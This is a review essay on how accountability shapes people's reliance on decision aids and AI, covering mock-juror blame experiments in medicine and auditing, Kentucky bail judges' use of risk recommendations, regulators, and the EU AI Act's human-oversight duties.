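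The workers' fear of a penalty seems realistic. Some were later paid to evaluate other workers, with a financial incentive to favour those who would be most accurate in the next job. They took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on the AI and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. A worker expecting such an evaluator should keep her own answer whenever she is more than 49% sure of it. But the evaluators weren't necessarily prejudiced, because a worker who reaches the same accuracy with fewer switches to the AI's answer may well be better at the task herself.

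Almog told workers that the specialist would judge them only by how accurate they were likely to be in the same task with the same AI. Almog also told some of them that the specialist had been assured of their good track record, but this made no difference. If people worry about relying on the AI even under these conditions, they may worry more in an ordinary job, where nobody tells them exactly how they will be judged.

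The experiment shows what happens when the audience can also see how a person used the aid. It doesn't compare accountable people with unaccountable ones, because every worker was accountable for accuracy. The workers had recorded an answer before they saw the AI's, so the specialist would also see how often they changed their minds. That might be embarrassing even when the advice comes from a human, but the experiment didn't test this because no group received human advice.

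The effect doesn't depend on being paid to impress someone. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did a similar task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus, which depended on the accuracy of one randomly chosen answer. Half knew that the researcher on the call would also compare their use of the AI with the average. They used it 4.5 percentage points less than the other half, and their accuracy was 2.7 points lower. They had nothing to gain by impressing the researcher and didn't have to say anything.

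Doctors may have similar worries. Almog cites a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which physicians thought peers who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to reject good advice from an AI. Liu and Wu's experiment doesn't test this, because nobody told the physicians in it what colleagues or patients thought of the AI.

### How to test for defensive deference

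There is stronger evidence that people underuse an aid to protect themselves than that they defer to one for the same reason. Almog tested underuse by randomly varying what an evaluator would see and measuring both reliance and accuracy. For deference, Jones and colleagues show that people agree with an aid more when only disagreement requires an explanation, but fear of blame is just one possible reason. Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment in which they told people that their audience trusts an aid and then counted how often those people followed it against their own judgment.

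Such an experiment could give everyone the same cases, the same evidence and an aid with a stated accuracy rate. Some participants would expect to explain their decisions to a supervisor who had praised the aid, some to one who had criticised it, and some to one whose opinion they didn't know. If people choose what is easiest to defend, the first group should follow more of the aid's advice, right or wrong, and the second group less. The third group should do best if Tetlock is right that people think more self-critically when they don't know the supervisor's opinion.

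The experimenters should also ask participants privately, before each decision, how likely they think the aid is to be right. Someone who says 40% and follows it anyway is deferring defensively, but someone who says 70% may have taken the supervisor's praise as evidence that the aid is good. To find out how often that happens, the experiment would need another group that hears the supervisor's opinion but never expects to meet her.

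## How observers blame people who follow or override a machine

The insurance reviewer who refuses a valid claim because a refusal is easier to explain is guessing how others will judge her. Researchers have studied such judgments for more than twenty years. In the usual experiment, people read a vignette, a short story in which someone uses a decision aid and things go badly. They imagine they are jurors or patients and rate how much the person is to blame. The researchers vary what the aid advised and whether the person followed it.

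An aid can be right or wrong, and a person can follow or override it, so there are four cases. The table describes them for a radiologist who uses an AI system to check brain scans for bleeding.

| | She follows the AI | She overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | She reads the scan correctly | She misreads a scan that the AI got right |
| The AI is wrong | She makes the same mistake as the AI | She corrects the AI's mistake |

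Following the AI when it is wrong can be either an omission error or a commission error.

People rarely sue over a correct diagnosis, so most experiments compare people who erred by following wrong advice with people who erred by overriding correct advice. Some also include a person who had no aid, to test whether having an aid raises or lowers blame.

### Early experiments with doctors and auditors

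Pezzo and Pezzo (2006), in *Physician Evaluation after Medical Errors*, had 166 medical students and 154 other undergraduates read about a doctor whose patient came to harm. The doctor had agreed with a computer aid, followed it against his own opinion, defied it, or not used one. Readers found him less at fault if he had agreed with the aid or followed it. If he had defied it, they blamed him about as much as a doctor who hadn't used one. The medical students were more lenient than the undergraduates, but they correctly predicted how harsh the undergraduates would be.

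In a smaller experiment with 59 undergraduates, Pezzo and Pezzo also included a doctor who got the diagnosis right. Using an aid made a bad outcome look less bad and a good outcome less good, as if readers gave the computer part of the blame or credit.

Other studies found that people think less of doctors who use an aid. Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, ran four experiments with students, patients in a clinic waiting room and medical students. In all four, people thought the doctor who used no aid was the best diagnostician. The medical students thought so whether the other doctors had followed the aid or overridden it.

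Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) found in *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?* that readers rated an unaided doctor above one who used a computer, but not above one who consulted an expert colleague. The lower rating therefore isn't simply a dislike of doctors who ask for help. According to The Hospitalist, readers also held the doctor who used a computer less responsible for bad outcomes. Doctors therefore have a reason to avoid the aid if they want to impress patients, and a reason to use and follow it if they are worried about lawsuits.

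The aid's reliability can also affect blame. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) asked mock jurors about auditors who had failed to detect a problem in a company's accounts. If the aid was highly reliable, jurors held an auditor who overrode it more responsible than one who hadn't used it, and an auditor who relied on it less responsible, even though the aid had been wrong. If the aid was unreliable, using it made almost no difference. Rufus's study of 226 jurors, *Effects of Decision-Aid Use on Evaluations of Tax Preparer Liability*, found instead that jurors were more lenient towards a tax preparer who had followed an aid, however reliable it was.

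Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2008) came closer to a real trial in *The Influence of a Physician's Use of a Diagnostic Decision Aid*. They sent people across the United States a DVD of a malpractice case about possible appendicitis. Versions of the case differed in whether the doctor operated, whether the patient had many symptoms or few, and whether the doctor had used a scoring aid based on the symptoms. Some doctors went against the symptoms without having an aid, so the researchers could separate the effect of defying an aid from the effect of making a poor decision.

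Jurors were more likely to side with the doctor if his decision fitted the symptoms. Whether he used the aid did not affect the verdict. But among jurors who found him liable, those who saw him override the aid wanted to punish him more than those who saw him follow it.

*DOES DECISION AID USE INFLUENCE MALPRACTICE VERDICTS?* (2006), an earlier conference report by the same researchers, apparently on the same trial, gives a different result for the verdicts. It reports that jurors were more likely to find the doctor liable if the aid had indicated appendicitis and he had ignored it. The journal article is the later and fuller account, but the change suggests that the effect on verdicts depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Both versions report harsher punishment, a result based on only the 249 of 655 jurors who had not cleared the doctor.

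### Choosing a chemotherapy dose

These early aids mostly applied fixed rules or scores, but newer AI systems can recommend treatments that differ from normal practice. Some legal scholars worried that doctors who accepted such advice would lose in court. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this concern with a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or one five times as large. The physician accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient.

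Tobia and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,356 American adults who judged a physician's decision to accept or reject an AI's advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with a higher rating meaning less blame. The researchers count the AI as wrong when the physician accepted its advice and right when the physician rejected it.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 American and 1,358 German adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

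| AI advised | Physician gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Larger dose | Larger dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Larger dose | Standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Standard dose | Larger dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In the 2020 figures, following the AI raised a physician's rating by 1.22 points at either dose, from 4.55 to 5.77 for the standard dose and from 3.87 to 5.09 for the larger one. Giving the standard dose instead of the larger one raised the rating by 0.68 points, whether or not the physician had followed the AI. Jurors therefore gave credit for both, but almost twice as much for following the AI.

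This explains why rejecting standard advice looked so bad. A physician who did so lost 1.22 points for not following the AI and 0.68 for not choosing standard treatment, a total of 1.90. One who rejected unusual advice also lost 1.22 points but gained 0.68 for choosing standard treatment, a net loss of 0.54.

Tobia and colleagues excluded the many participants who failed questions checking whether they had understood the story. Assuming the four groups started out about equal in size, they excluded roughly 22% of people who read that the physician accepted standard advice and 45% of those who read that the physician rejected unusual advice. Such uneven exclusions could distort the comparison, but the researchers report that the results hold when they include everyone.

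Tacconelli and colleagues describe their American results as a replication. The four ratings fell in the same order, but the benefit of following the AI was only 0.42 points, about a third of the earlier result. A drop that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Tobia and colleagues predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common, because people tend to think that what is usual is reasonable. The smaller effect in 2023 suggests the opposite. However, the later study worded its question differently and explicitly asked people to imagine a lawsuit, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Americans had become less impressed by AI.

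German adults gave a physician even less credit for following the AI, at 0.30 points with the standard dose and 0.07 with the larger one. In German malpractice cases, the opinion of a court-appointed medical expert usually matters most, so Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it (6.03 compared with 5.31). They considered accepting unusual advice as reasonable as accepting standard advice.

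### The radiologist who missed a bleed

In the chemotherapy story, the AI always made a recommendation. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which Michael Bernstein of Brown and his colleagues asked mock jurors about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. In some versions the AI also missed the bleed, and in others it detected the bleed but the radiologist disagreed.

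Half the jurors sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives a slightly higher figure, 56.3%, for a radiologist working without AI. According to Penn State, jurors were more likely to find the radiologist liable when she had disagreed with the AI than when she had agreed with it.

Telling jurors how often the AI makes mistakes helped the radiologist. Some jurors learned the AI's false omission rate, which is the share of its "no bleed" results that are wrong. Only a third of these jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed. The reason isn't clear, but if the rate was low, jurors may have thought the radiologist had good reason to believe the AI. They may also have taken the figure as a reminder that some bleeds are hard to see.

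For a radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm, the more useful figure is the share of alarms that are false. If only one flagged scan in eleven shows the disease, as in the earlier cancer screening example, radiologists have to dismiss most alarms. Jurors who don't know this may think dismissing any alarm is reckless.

The researchers then tested whether the order of work matters. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 people read the same story, except that the AI always flagged the bleed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it. She missed the bleed in both versions.

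Jurors sided with the patient in 74.7% of cases when the radiologist who overrode the AI had read the scan once, and in 52.9% when the radiologist had read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, so reading the scan twice removed most or all of the extra blame for overriding.

The radiologist in this story had rejected the AI's finding, so jurors can't have been penalizing her for seeming to rubber-stamp it, which is the explanation AuntMinnie suggests. More likely, the first reading convinced jurors that she had formed her own opinion and not just dismissed the alarm. But she also spent more time on the scan, and the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

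A hospital might adopt double reading for this reason, but a radiologist who has already recorded "no bleed" may look for ways to justify that answer when the AI disagrees. Double reading would then make her mistakes harder to correct, even if it also made her easier to defend in court. The experiment couldn't detect this because every version of its story ended with the same mistake.

The experiments also leave out how jurors judge a radiologist who accepts a false alarm, a mistake that may leave the patient without a treatment he needed. She would also need to know this to tell whether accepting or overriding an alarm carries more legal risk. AJMC (2026) mentions another gap, which is whether reading a scan twice would protect a radiologist when the AI had missed the abnormality.

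### Which mistake observers punish more

The table sorts the main results by the two cases that end in a mistake.

| Experiment | Followed wrong advice | Overrode right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pezzo and Pezzo | Less fault than without an aid | About as much fault as without an aid |
| Lowe and colleagues, reliable aid | Less responsibility | More responsibility than without an aid |
| Lowe and colleagues, unreliable aid | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
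| Arkes and colleagues (2008), defying or heeding the aid | No effect on verdict, milder punishment | No effect on verdict, harsher punishment |
| Tobia and colleagues, standard advice | 5.77 for reasonableness | 3.87 for reasonableness |
| Tacconelli and colleagues, US adults, standard advice | 5.45 for reasonableness | 4.74 for reasonableness |
| Bernstein and colleagues, first experiment | 50% sided with the patient | More sided with the patient |

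Where there is a clear difference, observers blame the person who overrode correct advice more. The difference is largest when the aid is reliable or its advice matches normal practice, and it shrinks when the advice is unusual. Evidence that the person made an independent judgment also reduces the blame for overriding.

The evidence is weaker on whether people are blamed more when they have an aid than when they have none. Observers blamed auditors more for overriding a reliable aid, and seem to have done the same to radiologists who disagreed with the AI, but in Pezzo and Pezzo's experiment they did not blame doctors more for defying their aid.

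One explanation is that observers treat the aid's advice as a standard of normal conduct. *The effect of using diagnostic decision aids for analytical procedures* proposed that judges in audit cases might take an aid developed by auditors as a sign of what auditors normally do. In three studies with 628 people, Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, found that blame depended on who had broken a norm and not on whether that was a human or a machine. If following the aid is the norm, someone who overrides it and fails has broken the norm, and so would be blamed more than someone who follows it and is unlucky.

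Observers may also find it easier to imagine how the harm could have been avoided when a person overrode correct advice, because the right answer was on the screen. To avoid the harm, a person who followed wrong advice would have had to find the right answer herself.

There is little evidence on how observers judge people who correctly override an aid, although employers would most like to encourage these people. If people get no credit for overriding the aid correctly and extra blame for overriding it wrongly, they have little to gain by disagreeing with it.

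### How much of the outcome was the person's doing

Observers may also misjudge how much the person contributed to the outcome. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2020) tried to compare people's impressions with a mathematical measure.

Thirty pairs of engineering students did a simulated factory inspection. One student used an ambiguous picture and an automated alert to decide whether each item was defective, while the other sat behind and watched. Each pair worked with two alert systems. The weaker system was about as good at spotting defects as the student and caught 69% of them. The better one caught 87% and raised fewer false alarms.

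Their measure of the user's responsibility is

responsibility = *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*)

where *X* is the user's choice, *Y* is the system's output and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. *H*(*X*) is how uncertain we are about what the user will choose, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is how uncertain we still are once we know what the system advised. If she always follows the system, no uncertainty remains and her responsibility is 0. If her choices have nothing to do with its output, her responsibility is 1. Someone who goes against the system one time in ten, when it raises an alert for half the items, has a responsibility of 0.47. The measure therefore isn't the share of decisions she made herself, and it isn't a measure of blame either.

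| | Weaker system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility with the best use of the system | 69% | 12% |
| Responsibility calculated from users' choices | 81% | 49% |
| Users' rating of their responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of users' responsibility, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Users and observers both recognised that users contributed less with the better system, but observers saw a smaller difference between the systems. With the better system, observers put users' contribution at 3.1, while users put their own at 2.5. Douer and Meyer conclude that observers may not take enough account of a very capable system, and so may blame users who were right to trust it.

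The users in this experiment trusted the better system too little, though, and overrode it so often that their calculated responsibility was 49% rather than the ideal 12%. Observers rated the users' contribution higher than the users themselves did, and perhaps higher than good use of the system would require, but not clearly higher than what the users actually contributed.

Douer and Meyer suspect that managers, who see less of the work, make larger mistakes than these observers did. They mention another of their studies, in a factory control room, where managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the measure justified. But in their earlier *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), people rated another person's responsibility much like their own, so the bias may depend on how the observer learns about the work.

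Drivers are a clearer example of people being blamed for something they could hardly control. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, participants read about a crash and divided responsibility among the driver, the car and its manufacturer. They mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that the automation had made it harder for her to avoid the crash. Douer and Meyer cite Madeleine Elish's term for people in this position, "moral crumple zones", because they absorb the blame when a system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

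Sharing responsibility with an adviser doesn't necessarily reduce punishment. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people judged someone who had followed or defied advice to act generously or selfishly. When the person followed selfish advice, they assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to an AI (average scores of 37.8 and 35.7, a difference of less than a tenth of a standard deviation). They did not punish the person any less when the advice came from a human. Ratings of responsibility may therefore be a poor guide to how much people would punish someone.

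### Failing to look and choosing to defer

Most vignettes leave out whether the person examined the evidence against the aid. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this ethically relevant. They argue that weak automation bias (not looking at the evidence) may be negligent because the person had a duty to pay attention.

They object to strong automation bias, in which a person looks but defers anyway, for different reasons. They argue that it interferes with the person's autonomy and that people making high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise human judgment. Their example is US Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003, who had noticed that some of the system's displays were wrong but still followed its classification of aircraft as threats, and three allied aircrew died.

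The distinction helps explain what a person did wrong, but it probably won't settle who is legally negligent. Participants in the chemotherapy experiments judged whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A physician who saw clear evidence that a dose was dangerous but gave it because the AI recommended it could fail that test, even if she had looked carefully. But deferring can be sensible if the aid is much more accurate than she is and the contrary evidence is weak.

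Ordinary observers don't seem to share the objection to deference. Pezzo and Pezzo's readers found a doctor less at fault when he followed the aid, whether or not he agreed with it. But disagreeing with the aid isn't the same as having clear evidence that it was wrong. A better test would describe two doctors who follow the same wrong advice, one without opening the patient's file and the other after reading a test result that contradicts it. If observers agree with Jovchevski and colleagues, they should call the first doctor careless and the second too deferential, though they might well blame the second more.

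### From vignettes to verdicts

The lowest average rating of a physician's decision in the chemotherapy experiments was 3.87 out of 7, which is close to the middle of the scale, and a rating like that is not a finding of liability. Tobia and colleagues point out that real jurors would also hear experts argue for and against following the AI. Good testimony might reduce the influence of the AI's advice, or increase it if jurors tend to believe experts who favour the technology. The DVD trial was the most realistic of these experiments, and its published account reports no effect of the aid on verdicts.

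Jurors also discuss a case before they decide, which could widen the difference between two cases. Suppose a court drew 12 jurors at random from people like those in the second radiology experiment. The chance that at least seven of them favoured the patient before deliberating would be 94% if the radiologist had read the scan once and 47% if she had read it twice. If every jury then sided with its initial majority, a difference of 22 percentage points in individual jurors' views would become a difference of 47 points in juries' verdicts. But discussion might also bring out considerations that most jurors had missed, and none of these experiments had jurors deliberate.

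Most malpractice claims never reach a jury. Tobia and colleagues argue that jurors' views still matter, because both sides consider a jury's likely decision when they negotiate a settlement. According to Tacconelli and colleagues, too few negligence cases have involved medical AI to check the experiments against real verdicts.

The stories also begin with a patient who has already been harmed, so they can't show which choice is less risky. That depends on the chance of harm as well as on how a jury would respond. Suppose a physician has noticed an allergy that isn't in the AI's data, and that following the AI would harm 5% of such patients while overriding it would harm 2%. Suppose also that every harmed patient would sue, winning 50% of cases if the physician had followed the AI and 75% if she had overridden it. She would then lose a lawsuit 2.5% of the time by following the AI and 1.5%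 of the time by overriding it. Overriding would be safer for both her and the patient, even though a jury would judge it more harshly.

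## What happens in workplaces

Vignettes can show how jurors might judge someone who overrides a machine. But to learn whether fear of that judgment changes what people do at work, researchers have to study people who really answer for their decisions. Some of the best evidence comes from judges who set bail.

Accountability is hard to study in real decisions because employers and courts rarely assign it at random. Researchers have to look for a new rule or a calendar date that affected some decisions and not others. They also often can't tell which decisions were right. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, for example, nobody can observe whether the defendant would have come back for it.

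### Cover for judges in Kentucky

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. Many judges get a risk score, which gives them information about the defendant but may also help them justify a release that goes wrong. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a change in Kentucky law to separate these two effects.

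Court officers in Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 on a checklist, mostly about their criminal records. They described each case to a judge by phone and could mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants, but the scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

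If the recommendation mattered only as information, it would not have changed judges' decisions, because they could already hear the risk level. If it protected them from blame, they would have released more low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money, but no more high-risk ones.

Albright's model explains why cover would have this effect. A judge weighs the blame for jailing someone against the blame for a release that goes wrong. Say that requiring money keeps half of defendants in jail, and that each one jailed brings the judge 1 point of blame, so the requirement brings her 0.5 points per defendant on average. If a bad release brings her 10 points, she will waive the money only for defendants with less than a 5% chance of missing court or committing a crime. If she can say that she followed the recommendation, and a bad release brings her only 4 points, she will waive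 it for anyone below 12.5%, even though her opinion of the defendants hasn't changed.

Albright analysed about 131,000 cases. Before the law, judges required no money from 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, judging by a comparison with high-risk defendants.

Defendants just below and just above 14 points are very similar, so comparing them gives a closer comparison. Even before the law, those just below were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail, partly because they had the milder label. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large, since only 16% of defendants with exactly 14 points avoided money bail.

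The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some may have been responding to a label they hadn't used before rather than to the recommendation. To check this, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had already used the label in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of between 4.6 and 6.2 points, so the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30–40%.

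The effect also appeared where the label could have given judges almost no information. Among people arrested for misdemeanours who had no risk factors, the share who avoided money bail rose about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

This is good evidence that a recommendation affects decisions separately from the prediction behind it. The evidence that it does so by protecting judges from blame is weaker, because Albright inferred this from the pattern of decisions and had no measure of how much blame judges expected. Judges may instead have been doing what the legislature asked. They also had to give a reason only when they disagreed with the recommendation, and in the experiment by Jones and colleagues, a requirement like this made people agree with an aid more. In a later abstract, Albright refers more cautiously to "changing the cost of certain decisions", which could include the effort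 of explaining a decision as well as the blame for it.

Even after the law, the judges often departed from its recommendations, requiring money from roughly half of the defendants for whom it recommended none.

Albright also cites Hausman's study of US immigration detention, where releases fell by half after the agency removed recommendations to release. That fits the Kentucky result, but the agency changed its risk predictions at the same time.

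### Citing the score

For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of them. One judge said that he sometimes used the risk score "as a justification" for a decision that a victim opposed, such as releasing the defendant.

In most of the hearings Esthappan watched, the judge began by saying that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When judges went against a score, they habitually said they were doing so "despite" the score and added a few words about the case. In one hearing, a lawyer was arguing for release on the basis of a low score when the judge interrupted and ordered detention because the charge involved a gun with a high-capacity magazine.

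Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores when it helps them politically and ignore them when it doesn't. This isn't quite defensive deference, because a judge who has already decided to release someone and then mentions the low score hasn't deferred to it. The score makes her decision easier to defend but may not have affected the decision itself. The interviews can't show how often a score changes a decision, and judges may not know themselves. The Kentucky figures suggest that recommendations sometimes change decisions.

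Some judges also described behavior closer to ordinary automation bias. Judge Brown said he tries to understand why a defendant has a high score, but that when he is in a hurry, he opens the file and goes straight to the number. Hearings most often lasted about five minutes, and judges complained that many defendants had no lawyer to supply the missing facts.

These judges were accountable to the public, but mainly for releasing defendants who then hurt someone, which makes the news. In two of the four counties they stood for reelection, and judges in one county had a rule about not making a decision today that would put them in the newspaper tomorrow. Unnecessary detention usually doesn't make the news, and Esthappan found no comparable public process for holding judges to account for it.

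This pressure rises before elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that just before competitive partisan elections, judges who were running became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. The share of defendants who missed court or got into trouble before trial hardly changed.

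That is unusually direct evidence, because the timing of an election has nothing to do with how dangerous a defendant is. It is also discouraging. Detaining more people should reduce misconduct slightly even if judges choose them badly, since people in jail can't miss court. The small change in misconduct suggests that most of the extra detainees would have behaved if released, or that there were too few to affect the overall rate.

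However, a judge who detains a high-risk defendant is both following the algorithm and looking tough on crime. Recommendations to release would help to tell these motives apart. Before an election, a judge who follows the algorithm for protection from blame should follow more of those recommendations too, while one who wants to look tough should follow fewer.

### Regulators and clinicians

Professionals in public agencies answer to colleagues or outside experts more often than to voters, and these people may know enough to recognise a bad explanation. *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022) tested whether professionals judge better when they expect to explain themselves to such people. The experiment had no automated aid, but participants had to read conflicting evidence carefully, as checking an aid often requires.

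The case concerned a bankrupt semi-public organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Participants read 18 pieces of information, half pointing to guilt and half pointing away from it. They had limited time and couldn't take notes or go back. Then they rated how likely mismanagement was and justified the rating from memory.

The first two groups were 86 students and 77 professional regulators. Nearly half of the regulators recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students. But the regulators were no less prone than the students to give too much weight to whatever they had read last.

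Some people in both groups also read that an outside expert or their organisation would assess their judgment. This made no difference to either group. Schillemans talked to participants afterwards and found that some had missed or disregarded the message.

He therefore repeated the experiment with 85 judges and other legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face to the professors and colleagues in their workshop. Those people recalled more of the evidence and made fewer mistakes, by roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations respectively. They did not weigh the two sides against each other more than the other participants did.

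The abstract describes this as a benefit for professional regulators, but the group that included them showed no effect. Schillemans did not compare the two manipulations within one group, so while the stronger manipulation may well explain the difference between the groups, the different professions or changes to the task could also explain it. Still, the result makes the null finding among airline pilots a little easier to understand, since professionals can respond to accountability, but perhaps only when they can picture the people who will question them.

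Holding an agency accountable differs from holding individual officials accountable for their decisions. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) compared competition authorities in 30 OECD countries and found that formal political accountability did not improve the quality of their work. An agency that sends an annual report to parliament may never ask an official to explain how she decided a particular case.

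In medicine, the evidence is mostly about how other people would react to doctors' decisions. The mock-juror findings that Brown University reports give radiologists a reason to defer to AI, but they don't show that radiologists do. Penn State mentions research in which AI led physicians to change their minds about treatment, but the physicians may have found the advice convincing rather than worried about having to answer for ignoring it.

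Albright quotes a school therapist on how hard it is to overrule an algorithm that has flagged someone as high risk: "and you're just going to let them go?" A hospital could test how common this worry is when it starts keeping the AI's results in patients' records, where a lawyer could later find them. If doctors then overrode the AI less often, with the same system and similar patients, fear of liability would be a likely reason.

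### What the EU will ask of a human overseer

Lawmakers often try to make automated decisions safer by requiring a person to oversee them. The EU's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in hiring, education and migration. *Article 14* (European Commission) requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to supply it in a way that lets overseers understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), this seems to be the first time EU law has named a cognitive bias.

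The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that organisations that use these systems, called deployers, must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

None of these duties applies yet, because a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them in July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the postponement applies to the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include both articles. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards for complying with them are late.

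Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the duty to make people aware of automation bias falls on providers, while deployers control many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. They argue that adding a warning to the manual shouldn't be enough to meet a provider's duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. The evidence on whether awareness reduces errors is mixed. In Skitka's crew experiment, teaching students about the bias probably reduced commission errors but had no clear effect on omission errors.

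Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance, so it could also encourage overseers to trust the system too little. Laux and Ruschemeier note that providers may have an incentive to design systems whose overseers override too much rather than too little. The extra errors would then harm both the deployer and the people whose applications the overseer wrongly rejected.

It would be hard to prove in court that an overseer had succumbed to automation bias. One bad decision is rarely enough, since anyone can make a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine working conditions and time stamps, which might show that someone approved files faster than she could have read them.

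Even then, people may disagree about whether the decision was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider says it should select women at no less than 80% of the rate for men. From ten men and ten women, it picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but picking one more woman would have raised it to 100%. An overseer who approves the list may have trusted the system too much, or she may have sensibly decided that the sample was too small to prove much. Missing the provider's target also doesn't determine whether the selection was lawful.

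### Whether naming someone is enough

Making a named overseer responsible for a decision does not guarantee that she will check the automated advice. The law makes the judges in Esthappan's study responsible for every decision, but some of them still went straight to the score when they were short of time.

| What an overseer needs | In Esthappan's courts | In the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Hearings of about five minutes | "Necessary support", with no minimum time |
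| Information | Arrest reports, brief arguments and sometimes no defence lawyer | Help with understanding the system and its output |
| Authority | Judges could depart from the score | Power to override, reverse or stop |
| Someone who asks for reasons | Voters and newspapers, mainly after a bad release | Nobody specified in Articles 14 and 26 |

The AI Act is most specific about authority, which the judges already had, and vaguer about time. Article 14 helps overseers understand the system but doesn't guarantee them independent evidence about each case. A recruiter can't discover that the AI misread an applicant's qualifications if she sees only the score and an explanation of how the AI calculated it, without the application itself.

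Formal authority to override may also be of little use if an overseer needs her manager's approval each time or falls behind on her targets whenever she stops to investigate. The Kentucky judges could override with just a few words, and they often did.

When AI is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. If each person independently catches 60% of false matches, together they will miss 16%. If the second person skips the check, assuming the first has done it, they will miss 40%, the same as one person working alone. Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone, but neither member had the job of separately confirming what the other had checked.

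A rough calculation shows where accountability could help. Suppose an AI system makes 100 mistakes a year, spread evenly over its cases, and the overseer has time to check half of the cases properly. The information she can get reveals 60% of the mistakes in the cases she checks, and she can act on 80% of those she finds. She can therefore correct at most 100 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 24 mistakes a year.

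If a worker has grown careless and checks only a fifth of the cases, she will correct about 10 errors. A colleague who regularly asks how she reached her decisions might bring that back up to 24, but more questioning won't increase it further unless her employer also gives her more time, better information or more freedom to act. With enough time to check every case, she could correct 48.
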